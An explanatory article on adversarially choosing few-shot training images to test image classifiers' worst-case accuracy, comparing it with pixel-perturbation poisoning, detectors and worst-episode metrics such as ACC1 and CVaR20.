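# Adversarial Selection of Few-Shot Training Sets as a Worst-Case Test of Image Classifiers

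## Few-shot classification and how it is usually tested

Few-shot image classification means recognising new classes of object after training on only a few labelled images of each, typically one or five. The classifier starts with a neural network that has already learned from many images of other classes, and the new images only adapt it to the new task. Researchers usually test a classifier by drawing the new images at random many times and averaging the scores. Since 2021, a smaller body of work has instead used an adversary that searches genuine, correctly labelled images and picks the few that make the classifier perform as badly as possible.

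### A task with five images

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, describe a task with five classes: snail, red pepper, bed, plain (the landscape) and telephone. The images are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and none of the five classes appeared in the network's earlier training. The network is given one labelled image of each class. These five images are the few-shot training set, called the support set. The network uses them to assign any further image to one of the five classes. To measure accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues used another 200 labelled images per class, which form the query set. With one ordinary support set, a method called MetaOptNet classified 73.5% of the query images correctly.

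The number of classes in a task is its way, and the number of support images per class is its shot, so this is a 5-way 1-shot task. Most papers write "N-way k-shot", though some swap the letters. An episode is one run: someone draws the classes, a support set and a query set, adapts the model and records the score. The pool is the set of labelled images from which the support set can be chosen. Here it held 400 images per class, none of them in the query set, so even at one shot there are 400⁵, or about ten trillion, possible support sets for the same five classes.

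An embedding is the vector of numbers a network uses to represent an image. A good network gives images of the same class similar embeddings, even for classes it was not trained on. Comparing raw pixels instead is only slightly better than guessing. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016), it achieved 23.0% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing gives 20%. Adaptation is the step that turns a pretrained network and a support set into a classifier for the new classes.

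### How the support set becomes a classifier

The simplest adaptation involves no further training. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) averages the embeddings of each class's support images to form that class's prototype. It then assigns each query to the class with the nearest prototype, usually by squared Euclidean distance.

A toy example with two classes and two-dimensional embeddings shows how much the classification depends on the support images. Suppose two snail images have the embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 1), and two telephone images have (6, 2) and (8, 4). The query is a snail image with the embedding (4, 3).

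| Support images | Snail prototype | Telephone prototype | Squared distance to snail | Squared distance to telephone | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of each class | (2, 2) | (7, 3) | 5 | 9 | snail |
| First of each class | (1, 3) | (6, 2) | 9 | 5 | telephone |
| Second of each class | (3, 1) | (8, 4) | 5 | 17 | snail |

All three rows use the same network and query, and every support image is correctly labeled, yet the network classifies the query as a telephone in the middle row. With one shot, each class's prototype is the embedding of its only support image, so averaging can't reduce the effect of an unrepresentative image. Real embeddings are much longer; the network that Snell and colleagues used on photographs produces 1,600 numbers per image.

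Snell and colleagues also point out that this rule is a linear classifier. For a query embedding z and a prototype c, the negative squared distance expands to −|z|² + 2c·z − |c|². The first term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the prediction. The other two terms are a weighted sum of the query's features plus a constant for each class, and the support images directly set the weights, 2c.

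Other methods fit those weights instead of reading them off an average. They keep the embedding network frozen during the episode and train only a linear "head", the last layer, on the support embeddings. R2D2, which Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, introduced, uses ridge regression: it minimises the squared error between scores and labels plus a penalty on large weights. The solution has a closed form,

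W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y,

where X holds one support embedding per row, Y holds the labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a 5-way 1-shot task their X has 5 rows and 72,576 columns. The formula needs the inverse of a 5-by-5 matrix only, so the fit is fast, but it also means that five points must settle a classifier in a space of 72,576 dimensions.

*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) introduced MetaOptNet. Its best-known version fits a support vector machine, which finds the boundaries with the widest margin between classes. As with ridge regression, the weights for each class are a weighted sum of the support embeddings. The fitted head was more accurate than prototypes when the embeddings had many dimensions. With a 12-layer network, it reached 62.64% on 5-way 1-shot tasks, against 59.25% for prototypes, but took 78 milliseconds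 per episode instead of 60. It had no advantage with a four-layer network.

A third approach changes the whole network. In model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed, adaptation consists of a few steps of gradient descent on the support set. One step replaces the parameters θ by

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

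where L is the loss on the support images and α is the step size. The earlier training searches for a starting θ from which such steps work well on query images. On photographs Finn and colleagues took ten steps at test time.

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a normal classifier trained on all the training classes, rather than from a specially prepared starting point. It replaces the classifier's output layer and trains the new layer on the support set, either alone or together with the layers beneath it. *Hard-Meta-Dataset++* (Basu, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) divides the field by this difference in how the base network is trained. In meta-learning, the network trains on a long series of artificial episodes that imitate the test. In transfer learning, it first trains on a large dataset in the usual way and learns about the new task only from the support set.

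Much current work starts from a vision-language model. The standard example is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text and matches an image to the description that fits it best. Class names such as "snail" are therefore enough to give a usable classifier, which the labelled support images then improve. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this without training. It computes the gap between each support image's true label and CLIP's initial scores, then corrects a query's scores according to how closely the query resembles the support images. An extended version that also adjusts the class vectors averages 83.57% accuracy over eleven datasets with 16 images per class. Other methods learn better text prompts, shift the class vectors, or update some of the encoder's weights.

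Few-shot results that rely on text are hard to compare with those of image-only methods, because they also depend on how the text is worded. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) tests two descriptions of each class, a plain class-name template and a detailed visual description, and adapts CLIP afresh in every episode. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) avoids CLIP in its main experiments, on the grounds that class information from language is a confound. Image-only prototypes are also still used with modern networks. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026) tunes them on frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 embeddings, in a setting where new classes arrive in stages.

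### Random episodes and their average

Vinyals and colleagues established the N-way k-shot test that the field still uses. The tester holds some classes out of training. For each episode, the tester randomly draws N of these classes (say, five), k support images of each (one or five), and a separate batch of query images, often 15 per class. The model adapts to the support images, and the tester records the share of query images it labels correctly. The tester reports the mean share over several hundred episodes.

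Snell and colleagues ran 600 such episodes and reported a mean one-shot accuracy of 49.42 ± 0.78%. The ±0.78 is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, and accuracy on single episodes varies much more than that. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random tasks, and Bertinetto and colleagues over 10,000 episodes. More episodes narrow the interval, but the average still measures how the method does on a typical draw.

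Most of the evidence on adversarial selection comes from four benchmarks.

- miniImageNet, from Vinyals and colleagues, has 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, with 600 images of 84 by 84 pixels in each. Later work settled on 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.
- CIFAR-FS, from Bertinetto and colleagues, divides the 100 classes of an older dataset, CIFAR-100, in the same proportions. Its images measure 32 by 32 pixels.
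- FC100 uses the CIFAR-100 images too, but keeps related classes on the same side of the split, so that the test classes resemble the training classes less. That makes it much harder. Lee and colleagues measured 72.2% for prototypes on CIFAR-FS at one shot and 37.5% on FC100 with the same type of network.
- Meta-Dataset, which Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, assembled, joins ten image datasets, from handwritten characters and sketches to fungi and traffic signs. Its tasks can have up to 50 classes and 500 support images, in unequal numbers per class. The usual report gives mean accuracy over 600 random tasks for each dataset. Later work added three more datasets, as *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes.

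miniImageNet is old but not retired. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) still uses it as a comparison table, along with CIFAR-FS and FC100. Scores have risen a good deal: *IPEC* (2026), a method that keeps improving its prototypes at test time, reaches 83.98% at one shot. Part of the rise since 2017 has little to do with the adaptation rule. For prototypical networks alone, *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation* lists 62.29% with a 12-layer network, while *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) quotes 55.85% from an implementation with a network about three times the size. An accuracy figure means little unless the network and its training come with it.

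Work on CLIP often does not use episodes. *Structured-Condensed Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2026) argues that five-class tasks are far from practical use, where a system may have to tell hundreds of categories apart. In the alternative protocol, the model adapts to all the classes of a dataset at once, with k labelled images of each, and the tester scores it on a fixed test set. The choice of the k images is then the only source of randomness, and testers try only a few random draws. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025), which uses 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class, averages over three draws for each setting.

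The baseline for all these scores is random guessing, which gets 1/N of the queries right in a balanced N-way task, or 20% for five classes and 2% for fifty. Over a thousand queries, random guessing among five classes would score within a percentage point or two of 20%. A score of 5% is therefore well below chance, and the classifier must be putting images into wrong classes more consistently than random guessing would. Agarwal and colleagues found support sets that push every method they tried below chance.

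Random episodes rarely include unusually bad support sets. Twenty test classes can form 15,504 different groups of five, so 600 episodes cover fewer than 4% of the groups and test most of those only once, with one of trillions of possible support sets. That may be enough to compare methods on typical data, but it gives little idea of how badly the same model could do on the same five classes with other, equally genuine images. Adversarial selection tests this by choosing examples that make the classifier fail.

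## Choosing examples compared with altering them

In adversarial selection, the adversary controls only which of the available images the model learns from, not their pixels or labels.

### The objective and its constraints

Let P_c be the pool images of class c. A support set S takes k images from each P_c, and adaptation turns S into a classifier f_S. The adversary looks for

S* = argmax_S Pr[f_S(x) ≠ y], with S_c ⊂ P_c and |S_c| = k for every class c,

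where x is a future query image, y is its true label and S_c is the part of S that belongs to class c. Nobody can compute this probability over all future images, so in practice the adversary counts errors on a query set.

Agarwal and colleagues minimise accuracy on the query set directly. Basu and colleagues give each pool image a weight of 0 or 1, allow at most k weights of 1 per class, and maximise the model's loss on the queries. The two goals usually agree, but a set can also have a high loss because the model is very confidently wrong about a few queries. Unlike accuracy, the loss changes smoothly, so its gradient can be used to find worse images. With 400 images per class and five shots, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁴ possible sets, too many to try. Practical methods, such as Agarwal and colleagues' greedy search, therefore only approximate the worst one.

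Each constraint rules out an easier way to break the classifier. An adversary who could edit labels would swap "snail" and "telephone", which would ruin any method, and we would learn nothing about the images. One who could set the number of images per class might give one class a single image and another a hundred. Basu and colleagues allow unequal numbers but take them from Meta-Dataset's ordinary random sampler, so the adversary does not control them. Agarwal and colleagues also forbid repeats, since otherwise a 10-shot set could consist of one bad image repeated ten times. The pool excludes the query images because a model should not be scored on images it has just learned from. The images must also be real and unaltered, which makes the result relevant to people who will never face an attacker.

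The objective applies to the whole set because an image may cause an error only in combination with certain others. In the toy example, the first snail and the first telephone together gave the wrong label. If the first snail is paired with the second telephone instead, the query is again closer to the snail (a squared distance of 9, compared with 17 to the telephone). Pairing the second snail with the first telephone gives a tie.

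### What the adversary must know

The adversary needs the pool, a copy of the model, and labelled images that resemble the future queries. Agarwal and colleagues' search only requires adapting the model and counting its mistakes. Gradient-based methods also need access to the model's internals.

The queries are the hardest part for a real attacker, who can't know exactly which images the model will see later. Agarwal and colleagues used the same 200 queries per class to guide the search and to score the result, so part of the damage might be specific to those images. It is possible to bound how large that part is. Suppose there are M possible support sets and m independent queries. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, then implies with 95% probability that no set's true accuracy exceeds its measured accuracy by more than

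√((ln M + ln 20) / 2m).

For one shot, M is 400⁵ and m is 1,000, so the bound is about 13 percentage points. A set that scored 5% during the search would therefore score below 18% on new images, which is still worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. At five shots the bound grows to 25 points, which is too loose to show that accuracy would stay below random guessing. Both bounds apply only if the new images come from the same source as the search queries.

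### Who could be in this position

An evaluator playing the attacker has all three things by design. A company that supplies labelled data may have them too, because it owns the pool, the model may be public, and it can set aside some images to stand in for future queries.

A person who contributes only a few examples to a shared collection has less control. In a prototype classifier, replacing one of a class's k images moves the class's prototype by only 1/k of the distance between the old embedding and the new one, so someone who contributes one image fully controls the prototype only when k = 1. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, argue that classifiers built on CLIP are commonly exposed to such contributors, because users often gather their few examples from open and possibly untrustworthy sources. They assume an attacker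 who knows the data and the model and controls up to T of the support images.

Sometimes the contributor is the user. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022) concerns recognisers that blind people train on photos they take of their belongings. Very few earlier studies of such tools had let people review their training photos. A user who always holds the camera too close, or photographs an object only from one side, could produce a bad support set without meaning to.

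Some evidence suggests that habits like this persist. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 online workers to train a recognition model with a few snapshots, test it and then train it again, with pay that depended on performance. The workers tried to vary their examples, for instance in viewpoint and lighting. But many had misconceptions about consistency and about how far the model could reason, and most kept the same strategy on the second attempt. Their own tests contained little variation and few edge cases, so they had little reason to change it.

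Basu and colleagues took queries that showed objects only from the front or back and searched for the support sets that hurt performance most. Those sets contained a much higher share of side views than the sets that helped most. A person who photographs everything from the side could therefore cause some of the same harm by accident.

Agarwal and colleagues can describe their failures as "adversary-free", even though they searched for them deliberately, because the worst accuracy in a pool depends on the model, the images and the queries, not on who picks the set. A security team can use that accuracy to judge what a hostile supplier could achieve, and a user with no adversary can use it to judge how bad an honest choice could turn out to be. However, a capable attacker would pick the bad set on purpose, while an honest annotator would have to pick it by chance, and Agarwal and colleagues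 say that support examples causing poor performance are not prevalent. The search therefore shows the honest user a possible outcome but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

### Altering the pixels instead

The better-known attack on support sets is poisoning by perturbation. The attacker keeps the images that the user drew, along with their labels, and changes the pixels slightly. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, look for a perturbation δ that solves

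max_δ L(f_{S+δ}; Q), with no pixel changing by more than ε,

where L is the loss on a set of "seed" queries Q. Their method has four steps:

1. Add random noise within the limit to the chosen support images.
2. Adapt the model to the altered support set and compute its loss on the seed queries.
3. Trace the gradient of that loss back through the adaptation step to each pixel.
4. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then cut back any change that exceeds the limit.

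Steps 2 to 4 repeat 100 times. The attacker optimises all the altered images together, so they can combine to mislead the model in a way that no single image could.

The main target was Simple CNAPS, which classifies by prototypes and also uses the support set to adjust its embedding network. Oldewage and colleagues altered 20% of the support images in every class, changing each pixel by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. They then measured accuracy on the seed queries and on new ones. For comparison, they also ran a "swap" attack, which takes less computation. It alters images one by one to fool a classifier that has already adapted, then puts them in the support set. The table gives percent accuracy over 500 tasks for five of the datasets.

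| Dataset | No attack | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Flowers | 89.1 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 78.7 |
| Sketches (Quick Draw) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |

The gap between the third and fourth columns measures the damage specific to the seed queries. It is real but modest. Even without that damage, the attack removed more than 70 points on aircraft, though it removed fewer on sketches and digits.

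This project went through several versions with different titles and conclusions, so figures from it should be cited with their version. A 2021 version, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, proposes a form of adversarial training that significantly improves robustness. All the numbers here come from the 2022 version, which concentrates on whether the attack carries over to other models. Its tables cover only Simple CNAPS, so a figure quoted for the older CNAPS method does not come from them.

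The attack transferred poorly to other models. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, Oldewage and colleagues altered half the support images and allowed changes of up to 30% of the pixel range. They call these changes mostly imperceptible, though changes that large seem likely to be visible. On the model used to craft the attack, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6%. When they gave the same images to a Simple CNAPS model with a separately trained embedding network of the same size, accuracy fell only from 40.1% to 28.9%. Even switching off the adjustable layers in the original network weakened the attack, and accuracy fell from 50.5% to 32.7%. The much simpler swap attack did about as well in both transfer tests.

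They tried several repairs. Relabelling the support images to match the second model's predictions helped most and lowered that model's accuracy to 19.2%, but the attacker must be able to see some of those predictions, and the swap attack again did about as well (21.4%). Without those predictions, the attack transferred well only when they altered the entire support set, and it transferred best when the changes were large enough to see. Since a real attacker rarely has access to the target's inner workings, they conclude that poor transfer prevents this attack from being used in practice.

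A perturbation is fitted to the gradients of one particular network, and another network may barely respond to it. The same may not be true of chosen images, since the features that make a photo of a snail unusual for one network might well make it unusual for another. The poisoning experiments don't show whether they do.

Selection is the more limited attack in another respect. Lai and colleagues let their attacker replace up to T support images or labels with anything, as long as the number of classes and shots stays the same. Swapping in another genuine image of the same class is one such replacement, so a guarantee that holds under their assumptions also covers the selection of up to T images. In adversarial selection, however, the adversary usually picks the entire support set.

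### Whether a detector would notice

Detectors exist for altered support images, and they might also catch chosen ones. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector based on how accurately a class's support images can be used to classify each other. In its tests, the attack altered all five support images of one class at a time. A classifier using the altered images did badly on real members of the class, but when it used some of the altered images to classify the others, it was almost always right. With miniImageNet, prototypical networks labelled a held-out support image correctly 67.9% of the time in clean sets and 99.9% of the time in poisoned ones.

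High agreement alone is not proof of tampering, since clean images of a uniform class also agree. The detector therefore adds a filter that tends to remove small perturbations, such as a median filter or an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct images). It sets aside one support image of the class, q, and keeps the rest, A. It scores q using A, scores it again using the filtered images r(A), and adds up the absolute changes in the class scores:

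U = ‖h(r(A), q) − h(A, q)‖₁,

where h gives the model's score for each class. A set with a U above some threshold counts as poisoned. If A was altered, filtering moves its embeddings back towards the true class while q stays where the attacker put it, and the scores change sharply. If A was clean, the filter has little to remove.

With the autoencoder, the detector's AUROC was between 0.942 and 0.999 across three classifiers, two datasets and two types of attack at full strength. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set gets a higher U than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Detection got worse when the attacker altered only one of the five images, partly because the detector may set aside that image and filter only clean ones.

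To extend the toy example to unaltered images, suppose that filtering shifts an unaltered image's embedding by 0.1 along the first axis and returns an altered image to its original embedding. The detector filters one of the snail class's two support images and sets the other aside. The score is the squared distance, and the telephone score doesn't change because only a snail image is filtered.

| Snail support images | Filtered image, before → after | Image set aside | Squared distance, before → after | U |
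|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | (1, 3) → (1.1, 3) | (3, 1) | 8 → 7.61 | 0.39 |
| Altered by an attacker | (6, 7) → (1, 3) | (7, 6) | 2 → 45 | 43 |
| Unusual, unaltered, chosen by an adversary | (6, 7) → (6.1, 7) | (7, 6) | 2 → 1.81 | 0.19 |

The training sets in the last two rows produce the same classifier. Both give a snail prototype at (6.5, 6.5) and a telephone prototype at (7, 3), so the snail query at (4, 3) is labeled "telephone" in both cases. Only the altered set has a high U, and the chosen set has a lower U than the ordinary one.

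Tan and colleagues did not run their detector on chosen sets, but their results suggest the same conclusion. Scores for clean images stayed consistent after the autoencoder's filtering, even for classes it had not seen in training. Chosen images are also clean, so if the detector occasionally flagged one, for example because its fine texture didn't survive the filter, that would be a false alarm about tampering rather than evidence that the image is a poor training example for its class. The method also needs at least two images per class, because it sets one aside and filters the rest.

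Detectors of unusual images are closer to what is needed. Tan and colleagues tested two as baselines, and both worked well in some settings but failed in others, even against altered images. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people check the support images they label, but admit that the harmful ones are hard to recognise. In the sets they display, the snails and beds all look normal, and only two kinds of image look questionable to them: a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a greyscale picture labelled "plain".

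## What random draws of the training set reveal and miss

Harmful support sets are hard to recognise by eye, so a simple way to find out how bad they can get is to draw many sets at random and look at the lowest scores. The scores vary widely, but only partly because of the support images.

### Four sources of spread

Two episodes with the same method can differ in four ways. The tester may have drawn different classes, and some groups of five are harder to tell apart than others. The support images may differ, and the query images may too, which matters most when there are few of them. If adaptation involves training, the result also depends on randomness in training, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the images. Prototypes and ridge regression don't have this randomness, so the same support set always gives the same classifier.

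The total variance across episodes is the sum of the four contributions,

σ² = σ²(classes) + σ²(support) + σ²(queries) + σ²(optimiser),

where each term is the average variance that its source adds once the sources before it are fixed. A user who needs to tell snails from telephones already knows the classes, so for that user the second and fourth terms are the real risk. The usual test reports only the combined effect of all four.

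Randomness in the optimiser can cause a large share of the variation in scores. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to find objects in images, using ten annotated images that the benchmark supplies for each domain. With these images fixed, scores still spread by 20–28% across random seeds. The main results come from single runs, and the paper recommends treating differences below about one point as ties.

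### What a confidence interval measures

Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, plotted the accuracy of LR-DC on 500 five-way, one-shot episodes from miniImageNet. LR-DC uses the old classes to generate extra training samples for the new ones. The mean accuracy was 68.96% (95% confidence interval 68.07% to 69.85%). The worst episode scored 37.33% and the best close to 100%.

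These figures are compatible because the interval concerns the mean of many episodes. If single episodes have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n independent episodes has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 of these smaller standard deviations to each side. Calling that distance Z gives

Z = 1.96σ/√n, and therefore σ = Z × √n / 1.96.

Here Z is 0.89 and n is 500, so σ is about 10.15 points. Fu and colleagues found that a Gaussian, or bell curve, often fits the accuracies well. Under a Gaussian with this mean and σ, 95% of single episodes would score between about 49% and 89%, and only about 7% would fall within the published interval.

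A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that a method is reliable. Fu and colleagues compare two methods, MixtFSL and CGCS. The published interval for MixtFSL is about four times as wide (±0.79 against ±0.20) because it is based on far fewer episodes, but its σ is slightly smaller (9.87 against 10.20). Applying the same formula to the 2017 prototype result, 49.42 ± 0.78% over 600 episodes, gives a σ of 9.7 points.

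Part of that spread comes from the small number of queries. Each of Fu and colleagues' episodes has 15 queries per class, or 75 in total, so a single query changes an episode's accuracy by 1.33 points. Even if every episode had the same true accuracy of 69%, scoring it on 75 random images would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. This sampling error accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in the 500 episodes. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, which comes from the classes, the support images and any randomness in training.

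### The worst few episodes

Fu and colleagues argue that a real user often gets only one episode, so the worst case matters more than the mean. They propose reporting ACC1, the accuracy of the worst of the 500 episodes, and ACC10, the mean of the ten worst. The table shows their one-shot results on miniImageNet for five methods. The means come from earlier publications, so LR-DC's mean differs slightly from the 68.96% above.

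| Method | Mean | σ | ACC1 | ACC10 | Mean − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DC | 68.57 | 10.28 | 37.33 | 42.72 | 37.73 |
| CGCS | 67.02 | 10.20 | 38.70 | 44.00 | 36.42 |
| Transductive fine-tuning | 65.73 | 10.97 | 24.00 | 33.73 | 32.82 |
| S2M2_R | 64.93 | 9.18 | 37.58 | 42.87 | 37.39 |
| Prototypes | 54.16 | 10.25 | 19.76 | 26.08 | 23.41 |

The methods rank differently by average accuracy than by worst-case accuracy. Fu and colleagues report that LR-DC beats S2M2_R by 3.64 points on average but has an ACC1 0.25 points lower. A single query changes accuracy by more than that, so the two are better treated as equal in the worst case. Transductive fine-tuning, which also uses the unlabelled queries during adaptation, is a clearer example. It beats S2M2_R by 0.8 points on average, but its ACC1 is 13.6 points lower and its ACC10 9.1 points lower. Prototypes, the simplest method in the table,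 fell to the level of random guessing in their worst episode, even though no adversary chose the training set.

LR-DC's lowest accuracy, 37.33%, is about what 500 episodes should produce. The lowest of 500 Gaussian draws lies, on average, 3.04 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 68.96 − 3.04 × 10.15, or about 38%. The same calculation gives about 30% for the lowest of 10,000 episodes and about 20% for the lowest of a million. ACC1 therefore needs to be reported with the number of episodes, because running more of them lowers the expected figure for the same method.

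Training can't minimise the error behind ACC1 directly, because that would involve all 500 episodes and the 500 classifiers they produce. Fu and colleagues instead use the mean minus three standard deviations as a surrogate, which motivates their proposed remedy. A Gaussian draw falls below this level 0.135% of the time, or about once in 740 episodes. For accuracies with any other distribution, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality,

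Pr(X ≤ μ − kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²),

guarantees that no more than 10% of episodes score that low.

The surrogate works fairly well for LR-DC and S2M2_R at one shot, but it can overestimate worst-case accuracy. At five shots on miniImageNet, the worst episode fell 2.5 to 12.5 points below the mean minus 3σ for all ten methods and variants that Fu and colleagues compared. Mean accuracies were mostly around 80%, which leaves less room above the mean than below it, so a symmetrical curve can underestimate how low the bad episodes go. Fu and colleagues call the surrogate far from perfect.

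None of these measures identifies the cause of a bad episode. The 37.33% episode might have had unrepresentative support images, five classes that look alike, or an unlucky batch of queries. To find out how much the support images matter, a tester has to vary them while keeping the rest of the episode the same.

### Changing only the support set

Kang, Yue and colleagues did this for medical images in 2026. In *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models*, they compared 13 ways of adapting BiomedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP, on eleven datasets that include X-rays, MRI scans and microscope images of tissue. For each dataset and number of shots, they followed the same protocol:

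1. Split the images once, with 30% in the pool and 70% in a fixed test set.
2. Draw 20 support sets from the pool, each with the same number of images per class, and give the same 20 sets to every method.
3. If a method involves randomness, train it three times on each support set and average the three scores.
4. Report the mean of the 20 resulting accuracies and the mean of the four lowest.

The last number is CVaR20, the mean accuracy over the worst 20% of support draws. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure of losses from finance. The protocol keeps the classes and queries fixed within each dataset. It also averages three runs, which cuts the optimiser's contribution to the variance to a third, so most of the remaining variance comes from the choice of support images.

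The remaining spread can be large. One dataset consists of chest X-rays in four classes for diagnosing COVID-19. On this dataset, CoOp, a widely used method that keeps the network frozen and learns the wording of the text prompt as a set of vectors, scored 33.9% with the worst of the 20 support sets and 74.4% with the best. Two related methods had ranges of 17.3 and 30.5 points on the same draws. The test set has 14,814 images, which keeps each classifier's sampling error below half a point. Neither a shortage of test images nor difficult classes can explain the 40-point range.

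Like CLIP, BiomedCLIP can work without a support set, and its accuracy then averages 54.35% over the eleven datasets. The table compares this with five of the adapted methods. Kang and colleagues' own method, PARA, combines the unadapted prediction with one learned from the support images.

| Method | Mean, 1 shot | CVaR20, 1 shot | CVaR20, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.35 | 54.35 | 54.35 |
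| PARA | 58.70 | 53.78 | 73.07 |
| BiomedCoOp | 56.89 | 49.08 | 69.48 |
| Tip-Adapter | 55.12 | 54.27 | 59.71 |
| CoOp | 50.12 | 40.12 | 62.98 |
| CLAP | 47.74 | 34.31 | 66.81 |

With one image per class, five of the 13 methods beat the unadapted model on average, but none did in the worst fifth of draws. A user with one of those support sets would typically have got better accuracy from the unadapted model. More images help considerably. Three methods have a CVaR20 above 54.35% with two images per class, and all 13 do with eight.

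A method can have a high CVaR20 because it learns little from its support set, since a method that ignored the set completely would have no spread across draws. Tip-Adapter, which compares each query with the stored support images, has the highest one-shot CVaR20 of all 13 methods, but it stays so close to the unadapted model that it gains less than one point on average. With 16 images per class, it falls far behind the others in the table.

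The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Some of these datasets are very unbalanced. In one set of skin images, 67% of the test set belongs to a single class, so a classifier can gain or lose a lot of accuracy just by favouring or avoiding that class. Kang and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. By that measure, 11 of the 13 methods beat the unadapted model at one shot on average, compared with five by accuracy. Some of the apparent harm from adaptation therefore comes from predicting the most common classes less often.

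CVaR20 is a much milder measure than ACC1. For a Gaussian, it lies about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 500 draws lies about three below. CoOp's results fit this closely. Its one-shot mean of 50.12% and average σ within a dataset of 6.95 points would give a CVaR20 of 40.4%, and the measured value is 40.12%. Fu and colleagues also computed the mean of the worst 100 of their 500 episodes, which is also the worst 20%. For LR-DC it was 53.54%, 16 points above ACC1. CVaR20 also has the practical advantage that it doesn't keep falling as the tester adds draws.

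### How much three draws can show

Most testers use far fewer than 20 support sets. Kang and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks for biomedical prompt learning average results over three runs, in which the support set and the optimiser's seed change together. Three random draws have a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing the worst fifth of support sets, compared with about 1% for 20 draws.

Ye and colleagues, whose training-free method corrects CLIP's scores, also use three draws. With four images per class, their method improved on its baseline by an average of 1.45 points over eleven datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between draws. On the scene dataset SUN397, however, the gain was 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. Averaging over many datasets before comparing the draws makes the gain look steadier than it would be on a single dataset.

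Other work uses extra draws to check a main result from one support set. *Steering to the Point* (Zhaksylyk, Christmann and Fritz, 2026) adapts models that outline objects in an image, using five annotated images per class, and repeats the whole procedure with two more draws. The method improved on the unadapted model in all 18 combinations of dataset and draw, which is good evidence that it helps. The size of the improvement is less certain. On videos of camouflaged animals, the Dice score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, rose by 0.271 in the main draw but by 0.139 and 0.236 in the others. The main draw gave the largest gain on five of the six datasets, so the main results probably overstate the improvement a little.

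In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) train a model on 90 annotated examples to predict where drivers look. With three random seeds, its predictions had correlations of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.61 with the drivers' actual gaze. From these three draws, the researchers reach the stronger conclusion that the model is "not sensitive to the specific random selection" of its training examples.

Three values are too few to show how much the correlation varies between training sets. Their standard deviation is about 0.015, but if the correlations follow a Gaussian distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends to 6.3 times the measured one. The true standard deviation could therefore be close to 0.1, in which case about one training set in 40 would give a correlation of 0.4 or less. With 20 draws, the interval would extend to only about 1.5 times the measured value.

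Another experiment in the same work suggests that the choice of frames does matter. Hamid and colleagues normally choose frames in which the driver's gaze shifts sharply. When they used random frames instead, still balanced across types of driving situation, the mean correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.54 and the standard deviation rose from 0.01 to 0.03.

### Why more draws still miss the worst sets

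Twenty random draws are enough for a rough estimate of the worst fifth of support sets, and 500 give some information about the worst 1%, but neither comes close to finding the worst set in the pool. After n random draws, an average of 1 in n + 1 of all possible support sets is worse than the worst one drawn, whatever the distribution of accuracies. For 500 draws, that is about 0.2%. Agarwal and colleagues' pool of 400 images per class holds about 10¹³ one-shot support sets, so on average about 20 billion of them would be worse than the worst one drawn.

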